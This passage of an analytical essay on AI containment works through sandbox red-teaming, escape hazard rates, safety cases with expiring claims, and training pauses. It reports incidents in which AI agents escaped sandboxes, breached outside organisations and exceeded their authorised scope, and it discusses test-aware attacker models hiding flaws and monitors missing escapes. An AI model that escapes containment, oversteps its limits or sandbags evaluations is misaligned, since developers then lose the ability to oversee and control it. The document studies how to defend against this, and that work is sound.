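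The September escape is better evidence, because OpenAI designed the monitors without knowing about it. Even so, two detections are weak evidence of how often the monitors miss an escape. A monitor that missed half of all escapes would still catch two out of two a quarter of the time. A developer would need to see a monitor catch 29 different escapes in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten. There will hopefully never be that many real incidents, but red-teaming can supply enough cases, provided that the developer records whether and how quickly the monitors detected each successful attack.

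### How strong the attacker should be

A sandbox that withstands today's best model may not withstand the next one. If the attacker in a test is no more capable than the contained system, a failed attack is evidence only that the barrier holds for now. The attacker needs an advantage over that system for the result to remain useful as the system improves.

In a laboratory, the contained system is often the strongest model available, so the developer cannot pick a stronger one to attack the barrier. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend attacking with checkpoints from the most advanced training runs, "subject to a safety analysis". This condition is necessary because the attacker has to be contained too. Using the newest checkpoint ensures that the attacker is at least as strong as the contained system, but any advantage has to come from something other than the choice of model.

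The developer can give the attacker more attempts. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so showing that an attempt has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of success takes about 30,000 failures. To show that the chance will still be below 1 in 10,000 after the time horizon has grown eightfold, the developer would need about 100,000 failed attempts today on the logistic curve from the three-year example, or about 200 billion on the Weibull curve. Extra attempts are therefore a poor substitute for a more skilled attacker unless the logistic curve is right, and even then copies of one model tend to overlook the same flaws.

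More time and computing power help with long attacks. Bova estimates that running costs rise in proportion to task length, so an attacker standing in for a system with 16 times the horizon should get at least 16 times the token budget. That budget makes such an attack possible, but the model may still lack the skill to use it well.

More access is probably the most reliable advantage. Testers can give the attacker the sandbox's source code, a map of the network or a valid password. They can also start it outside the sandbox, as if that layer had already failed, to find out what the virtual machine and network perimeter would stop on their own. If the help reduces the time a skilled human would need from 8,000 hours to 1,000, the success rate rises as much as if the attacker's horizon were eight times longer, whichever of the three curves is right. But the testers choose the help, and a future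 system might find a route on which none of it would have made a difference.

The size of the advantage should match the safety margin, because it has to cover the same growth. Let a be the factor by which the attacker's effective horizon exceeds the one that the contained system showed, E the elicitation gap, and D the doubling time in months. The test then supports the barrier for

D × log₂(a/E) months

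from the day of the test, where log₂ gives the number of doublings. With an elicitation gap of 2, this comes to:

| Attacker's advantage | Months if capability doubles every 2.9 months | Every 4 months | Every 5.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 8 | 11 |
| 16 | 8.7 | 12 | 17 |

A fourfold advantage would be too small for the developer in the earlier example, who waits one month for results and five for a stronger barrier. At a doubling time of four months, growth over those six months alone requires an advantage of about 5.7. Adding the six months between decisions raises the requirement to the full factor of 16.

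*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggests a buffer of similar size, but for a deployed model rather than an attacker. Its illustrative safety case allows for a year of expected improvement from scaffolding and prompting, plus further training worth 10 per cent of the pre-training compute. The developer has to prepare a new case once either buffer is used up. At one doubling every four months, a year of improvement is a factor of 8, or 16 with the elicitation gap. This is an upper estimate of the one-year buffer, because the four-month figure includes progress from entirely new models.

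A large nominal advantage is worth little if the attacking model holds back. A model that recognises the exercise could report some weaknesses and conceal others, and the contained system may be a copy of it. Testers can plant flaws to see how many the attackers report. If the attackers report 16 of 20 planted flaws and 40 real ones, the real total is probably about 50, so about ten remain unreported. This estimate assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. A deceptive model could also report the flaws that look planted and withhold others, so the method is better at detecting a weak attacker than a deceptive one.

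When a test finds many weaknesses and the developer fixes them, the repaired barrier is still untested. In July, OpenAI resumed testing with the known escape routes closed, and its agents found a new one the next day. Testers should attack again after every round of repairs, ideally with a different model or scaffold, and rely on the barrier only once a strong attack has failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes continuous testing of this kind, in which teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

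### Claims that can expire

The test results then have to go into the safety case. Buhl and colleagues divide a case into four components:

- the objectives, such as keeping the yearly chance of a catastrophe below a stated figure
- the arguments that the system meets these objectives
- the evidence for the arguments
- the scope, which is the set of conditions under which the case is valid

Typically, the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and someone with authority, such as a board or a regulator, uses it to make a decision. In some industries, the developer starts writing the case before building the system and updates it throughout the system's life.

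A safety case that is never updated can remain persuasive after it has stopped being true. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) ties each claim to an indicator that the developer keeps measuring, and sets thresholds at which the claim no longer counts as supported. For example, the claim that a model is too weak to defeat its sandbox might depend on the model's time horizon. Once the horizon crosses the threshold, the developer can no longer rely on the claim, even if nobody has noticed anything wrong.

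Revision can then proceed in a fixed order:

1. Mark the claim as unsupported.
2. Trace which other claims depend on it.
3. Collect new evidence, strengthen the barrier, or narrow the scope to conditions that the remaining evidence covers.
4. Have someone who did not write the case review the change.
5. Let the decision-maker accept the revised case or stop the work.

The thresholds are most useful if the developer sets them before seeing the results. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, discuss the danger of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They cite Greenblatt, who objects that safety cases are bad for developers' thinking and would rather developers collected evidence. Setting a threshold in advance partly answers this objection, because the developer commits to an observation that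 would count against the claim. It doesn't help if the developer chose the wrong indicator or raises the threshold whenever a model gets close to it.

There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, though most practitioners consider the method effective. Critics have argued that an adequate case is so difficult to write or review that a poor one gives false assurance. For containment, the most practical benefit may be that the developer has to write down what it is relying on, which makes it easier to see what a new checkpoint invalidates.

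### OpenAI's guidelines and the critique from safety engineering

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, eight days after the escape, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that such cases can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behaviour.

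The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for alignment training, containment and monitoring. The guidelines recommend red-teaming with recent checkpoints and attacking every service a model could access during training. They also call for storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, which would help investigators and preserve material for replays. Monitors should catch as many misaligned actions as possible, and a serious alert should reach an on-call person and pause the run automatically.

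An automatic pause would have closed September's gap between alert and decision. But it would also let false alarms interrupt expensive runs, so the developer will be tempted to make the system less sensitive.

Most of these recommendations describe good practice, but they do not by themselves amount to a safety case. As Buhl and colleagues define it, a safety case must argue that the outcome is safe enough, and "we tested with the best available techniques" describes only a process. OpenAI presents its guidelines as components of future safety cases, so it still has to make that argument. One recommendation does resemble a dynamic safety case: developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds that block further progress. For containment, a corresponding threshold would be the level of checkpoint capability at which training in the current sandbox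 has to stop.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance at the University of York, criticise earlier AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. In their view, these cases rest on the developer having tested the system at the end and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one step in that process. A safety case should therefore begin with development and continue until the system is retired.

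This criticism is especially strong for containment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing internal tests, and the September model was still in training, so a safety case written for release would have come too late for both. OpenAI's guidelines avoid this problem by applying during training, but they cover only the reinforcement learning stage, not internal or external deployment. Feakins and colleagues also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

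According to OpenAI's November post, a model needs a safety review before each step as it moves from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model's alignment. As the model gains access, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and controls on the surrounding system. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. An internal advisory group may examine their conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

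These reviews come closer to what Feakins and colleagues want, especially if each one updates the previous safety case instead of starting over. But a review between stages can miss growth in capability within a stage. The research stage contains many checkpoints, and a model could become too capable for its sandbox long before anyone proposes to move it to internal deployment. The stage reviews therefore need thresholds that apply between one review and the next.

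The aircraft analogy is imperfect. Engineers know roughly how much a bird weighs, and that weight is stable, whereas an AI system's capability can grow within four months. Engineers can also calculate an engine's strength from its design, but nobody can calculate what a model will be able to do from how its developer trained it. Developers therefore have to rely more on capability tests than Feakins and colleagues would probably like. Their preference for safe design is easier to satisfy for the barrier. A developer can argue from design that a missing network connection will stop a model, and that argument is more likely to hold after an upgrade than any test result.

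### One claim through a model upgrade

In a safety case, the claim "this sandbox holds for this model" depends on the model's test results. Suppose a developer measures a model's time horizon at 10 hours and decides that this calls for a 500-hour barrier. It applies the earlier margin of 16 and builds an 8,000-hour sandbox. With the elicitation gap of 2, the sandbox remains adequate until the measured horizon reaches 80 hours. Test results take a month and a new barrier takes five, so if the horizon doubles every four months, a test showing 28 hours is the last one that leaves enough time to replace the barrier.

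The safety case divides the claim into four parts, with invented thresholds:

| What has to be true | Indicator | Prepare a change at | Claim lapses at |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is too weak for the sandbox | Measured time horizon | 28 hours | 80 hours |
| The sandbox is as strong as assumed | Attack with a 16-fold advantage | A partial escape | A full escape |
| The model runs under tested conditions | Longest session | 8 hours | 10 hours |
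| Monitors would notice an escape | Staged escapes flagged within 30 minutes | Below 95 per cent | Below 90 per cent |

On 1 April the developer tests a new checkpoint. The results arrive on 1 May and show a horizon of 34 hours, compared with about 17 on trend. The model has passed the warning level and is about four months ahead of the trend. If growth continues at the usual rate, the horizon will reach 80 hours at the end of August and the claim will lapse. A stronger sandbox ordered on 1 May will enter service on 1 October, about a month too late.

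The old red-teaming result is also weaker evidence now, because the attackers had an advantage of 16 over the previous model but only about 4.7 over this one. When the developer repeats the attack with the new checkpoint and the same additional access, the agents escape completely through a service that still has an outside connection.

The claim now lapses immediately, whatever the time horizon. The escape also casts doubt on the estimate of 8,000 hours, and on any other sandbox whose strength the developer estimated in the same way. If the developer repaired the service, the old argument would hold again only after another strong attack had failed. The developer removes the connection instead, so the case no longer has to compare the model's skill with the barrier's strength for this channel. Its new indicator is a regular check that the connection is still absent. The developer attacks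 the remaining barriers again, and this time the agents fail.

The new checkpoint can work for 30 hours at a stretch, but the developer has tested the sandbox only in sessions of up to ten hours. The developer could test longer sessions, which would take time, or narrow the scope. For now, it limits sessions to eight hours, which keeps them below the threshold.

The developer also needs to test the monitors on the new model, because it may write down less of its reasoning than the old one, and replaying old transcripts would not show whether the monitors still work. OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The developer stages 100 escapes with the new checkpoint, and the monitors flag 93 in time. This is below the warning level but above the level at which the claim lapses, so the developer starts improving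 the monitors while work continues.

After an independent review, the developer now claims only that the sandbox, with the connection removed, will contain this checkpoint in sessions of up to eight hours until the end of August. The stronger sandbox is still not due until 1 October, so the developer has no argument for running the model in September.

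## What to do when the barrier is no longer adequate

The developer in the last example needs a way to contain its model through September, before its new sandbox is ready. It can try to finish the sandbox sooner, give the model fewer chances to get past the old barrier, stop the model from becoming more capable, or go back to an earlier model. These responses affect different parts of the hazard rate, and some take effect months sooner than others.

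### What each response changes

The hazard rate λ is the number of attempts r times the chance p that one succeeds. The chance p depends on the model's time horizon h and the barrier's difficulty d. As before, λ grows at the rate g. The times in the table are rough.

| Response | Effect on the hazard rate | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the barrier | Raises d, so p falls | Weeks to months |
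| Run fewer agents | Lowers r | Minutes |
| Shorten sessions or withdraw tools | Lowers r and the capability the model can use | Minutes to days |
| Pause training | Brings g close to zero but leaves λ at its present level | Immediate |
| Return to an earlier model | Lowers h, so p falls | Hours to days |

Halving the number of independent attempts halves λ on any curve, but how much time this gains depends on the curve. Suppose an attempt has a 0.01 per cent chance of success at the end of August and horizons double every four months. During September, that chance rises by about 10 per cent on the logistic curve, so the developer would have to cut attempts by about a tenth by the end of the month to keep λ steady. On the Weibull curve the chance doubles, and attempts would have to be halved. With a constant failure rate it more than quadruples, and attempts would have to fall by about three-quarters.

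A partial cut in the number of attempts may achieve nothing if they all depend on the same flaw. If a model can exploit a flaw in a tenth of its attempts, going from 1,200 attempts to 600 makes no practical difference, and even five attempts produce a breach 41 per cent of the time. The developer then has to either stop the attempts altogether or remove the tool or connection that lets the model reach the flaw.

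Pausing training keeps new checkpoints from making the problem worse, but the existing model can still get out. After two years in the three-year example, the hazard rate was 10.8 per cent a year. A developer who stopped training then and kept running the same agents would have a 10 per cent chance of a breach in the third year, compared with 19 per cent if growth continued. The pause also has to cover new tools and longer sessions, or capability will keep growing.

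The effect of pausing training depends on which kind is paused. In reinforcement learning, a model often acts through tools, so a pause stops any attempts to breach the barrier during training as well as capability growth. The model takes no such actions in pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict text, so delaying that stage only postpones later capability.

Returning to an earlier model reduces risk most where growth in capability is most dangerous. If the earlier model has half the time horizon, the 0.01 per cent chance falls by a third on the logistic curve and by a factor of about 38 on the Weibull curve. The developer must still have the old weights, and should check that the old safety case applies to the current sandbox. It must also remove any notes or accounts the newer model left behind, since the older one could use them.

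OpenAI did something similar in September, when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Customers kept the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But withholding a release does not by itself contain the model in the laboratory.

For the developer with the September gap, the simplest solution is probably to stop training at the end of August and leave the tools and session limits unchanged. The measured horizon then stays at 80 hours, where the old sandbox is only just adequate, until the new sandbox enters service. The developer loses a month of training.

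### Deciding before the old barrier fails

A stronger barrier helps only if it is in service before the old one becomes inadequate. So, counting from the day of the test, the old barrier must stay adequate for longer than it takes to get the results and build the replacement.

Let h be the horizon the test shows and h_max the measured horizon at which the old barrier stops being adequate. With the doubling time D, measurement delay m and lead time l from the margin formula, the condition is

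D × log₂(h_max/h) > m + l

Suppose a test shows a horizon of 20 hours and the barrier is adequate up to 60. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach 60 hours in 6.3 months. The test results take one month to arrive and a new barrier takes five months, so the condition is narrowly met. The developer has about ten days after the results arrive to order the new barrier.

If the horizon doubles every 2.9 months instead, the old barrier lasts only 4.6 months. The new one will be at least 1.4 months late even if the developer orders it the moment the results come in. A pause in all capability growth can close the gap if it lasts at least

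m + l − D × log₂(h_max/h)

months and starts before the horizon reaches h_max. Work on the new barrier has to continue in the meantime.

The developer doesn't know D exactly, so it can plan for growth that is too fast or too slow. If it plans for fast growth and growth turns out to be slow, it builds a barrier earlier than necessary. If it plans for slow growth and is wrong, it has to pause at short notice or keep running the model without an argument that it is safe. I expect the second mistake to be worse in most laboratories, though a developer that rebuilds its containment at every alarm will also waste much effort.

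### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, OpenAI learned that its containment had already failed, so it had to start with responses that work immediately. It stopped its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

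In late July, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned runs stayed on hold after that, while smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), 39 days after the company linked the attack to its own agents. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

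OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Its president, Greg Brockman, later said that the company had paused 25 per cent of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Monitoring adds a continuing overhead of roughly 20 per cent of the compute monitored, so a fully monitored workload on a fixed computing budget would shrink by about a sixth. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* notes that the overhead varies between training and evaluation.

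The summer pause gave OpenAI time to tighten isolation, extend its monitoring and set stricter requirements for the large run. But on 20 September, 23 days after that run restarted, a model in training escaped again. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) concludes that the August measures were insufficient. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network restrictions.

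In the second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models as well as training them, which cut the number of attempts to almost nothing outside its own security tests. It would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming. The red-teaming proved more useful, because repairing only the known gap would have left in place all the weaknesses that the red-teaming agents found.

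OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. It described the pause as a "real" competitive setback, again without quantifying it, and Business Standard reports that the red-teaming used a vast amount of computing power. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and moved frontier training offline. It did not establish when these models could safely have internet access again, and it decided for itself that it had met its conditions.

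Both pauses helped because of the changes OpenAI made to the barriers during them, and the delay to capability growth added little. If horizons double every four months, 11 days without growth avoids an increase of about 6 per cent, and two weeks about 8 per cent. The rebuilding took 73 days, from the discovery on 20 July to the restart on 1 October, even with many engineers reassigned to it. At the same rate, uninterrupted growth over that period would have made horizons about one and a half times as long.

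### Anthropic's narrower measures

Anthropic initially said that it did not need a similar pause. It told Axios that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Less than three weeks earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations.

Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This reduced exposure where a breach seemed most likely and let other training continue. A selective halt is less disruptive than a general pause, but it works only if the developer has correctly identified the risky environments. Capability can also keep growing through the training that continues.

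In November, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and had dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

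This is closer to what the lead-time condition requires, since Anthropic delayed growth before the new model existed. At a four-month doubling time, six weeks without growth would avoid an increase of about 27 per cent. The real effect is probably smaller, because smaller-scale research continued and Amodei acknowledges that it will make up for some of the delay. The delay did not reduce the hazard from the existing models, because they kept running.

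Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original start date and cannot check the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and its products continued to appear on schedule. The blog accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to proceed, just as OpenAI alone decides when its own work is good enough to restart.

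### Pausing when rivals do not

Anthropic once promised to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

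The obvious criticism is that a developer most needs a firm promise when it faces competition. Even without a promise, a company with a large lead can pause and stay ahead. In a related complaint, Tech Trenches called a slowdown pledge from June "a pledge that never has to be kept", since it applied only if every rival did the same.

Whether a stop rule works if rivals don't adopt it depends on its purpose. It works for containment in one laboratory, because a developer that stops running a model when its barrier is no longer adequate prevents that model from breaching the barrier, whatever other companies do.

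The effect on the total risk is less certain. If five developers each have a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year and one stops completely, the combined rate falls from 5 to 4 per cent. The other four developers' hazard rates would each have to rise by a quarter to cancel the benefit. That could happen if they rushed to take the absent company's customers, but Anthropic's argument does not establish that it would. A developer that falls behind may also lose influence over industry standards and the ability to study the most capable models. A sum of hazard rates does not include these losses.

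In the fast-growth example, the developer had to pause for 1.4 months, which a company with a lead of several months can do and stay ahead. But if each new barrier is late by the same amount, the developer is paused for 1.4 of every six months, or 23 per cent of the time. Rivals that don't pause would soon overtake it. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that holding back Anthropic's Mythos model from February to June probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months.

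The competitive argument is much stronger against long or repeated pauses than against a single pause of a few weeks to finish a barrier. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to pause for a few weeks and made only longer pauses depend on what its rivals did.

### The dispute over pacing

By September, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that the industry must improve capabilities more slowly so that prevention can keep up. In the lead-time condition, this means increasing the doubling time, D. The developer whose barrier would be 1.4 months late at a doubling time of 2.9 months could avoid the gap without pausing if the doubling time were at least 3.8 months.

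OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with staff shortly before (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). In public he supported pacing, which he distinguished from stopping. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as saying that pacing would be "well worth this cost" and that companies do not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin.

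Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His example supports the case for unilateral stop rules, because Meta could wait without its rivals' agreement. We can learn little from it about what happens when a company is behind and the necessary delay is long.

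Others think Amodei asks for too little. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an early pause and then an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. If talks failed, he would want developers to resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

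Lifland is mainly concerned with aligning superintelligent systems, which may take far longer than building a better sandbox. For containment, a delay of weeks or months can be enough if the developer knows what to build. His objection becomes relevant again if capability outgrows every barrier people can build in time, because then no finite lead time satisfies the condition.

Amodei's promise to stop also depends on what Anthropic believes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. It would be easier to hold a company to a stop rule that specified which test result triggers it.

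### Shared thresholds

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed common rules in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and those limits could change as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria at the first threshold would focus on how well models can be monitored, because monitoring has become harder as models have become more capable.

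The proposal addresses the competitive problem. OpenAI complains that it makes costly safety decisions, including the September pause, without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If all laboratories had to stop at the same threshold, the more careful ones would not fall behind. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces the idea to a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for shared measures of progress and agreed monitoring improvements for each threshold.

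The main measure would be perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Developers can calculate it with little compute, and it doesn't depend on having enough hard tasks.

But perplexity misses much of what matters for containment. Pachocki acknowledges that it does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and that values are hard to compare between laboratories. Like the compute triggers, it would miss new tools and accumulated context, so a model could become too capable for its sandbox without reaching the next threshold. The other evaluations would have to detect this, but OpenAI has not specified them.

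OpenAI also does not say who would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would have. It has published its own perplexity figures over time, but they come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

Amodei wants legislation that would let authorities halt training or deployment when a model lacks the safety and security appropriate to its capabilities, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Independent evaluators would have access similar to employees'. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the authorities could extend that period. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research if it judges internal use safe.

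The waiting period would give developers time to test a new model and strengthen its containment before the model speeds up further capability growth. But 90 days is shorter than the five-month lead time in the earlier examples, and the model could still attempt a breach while people use it for permitted research. A developer would need to make sure its barrier was adequate for the new model before the waiting period began.
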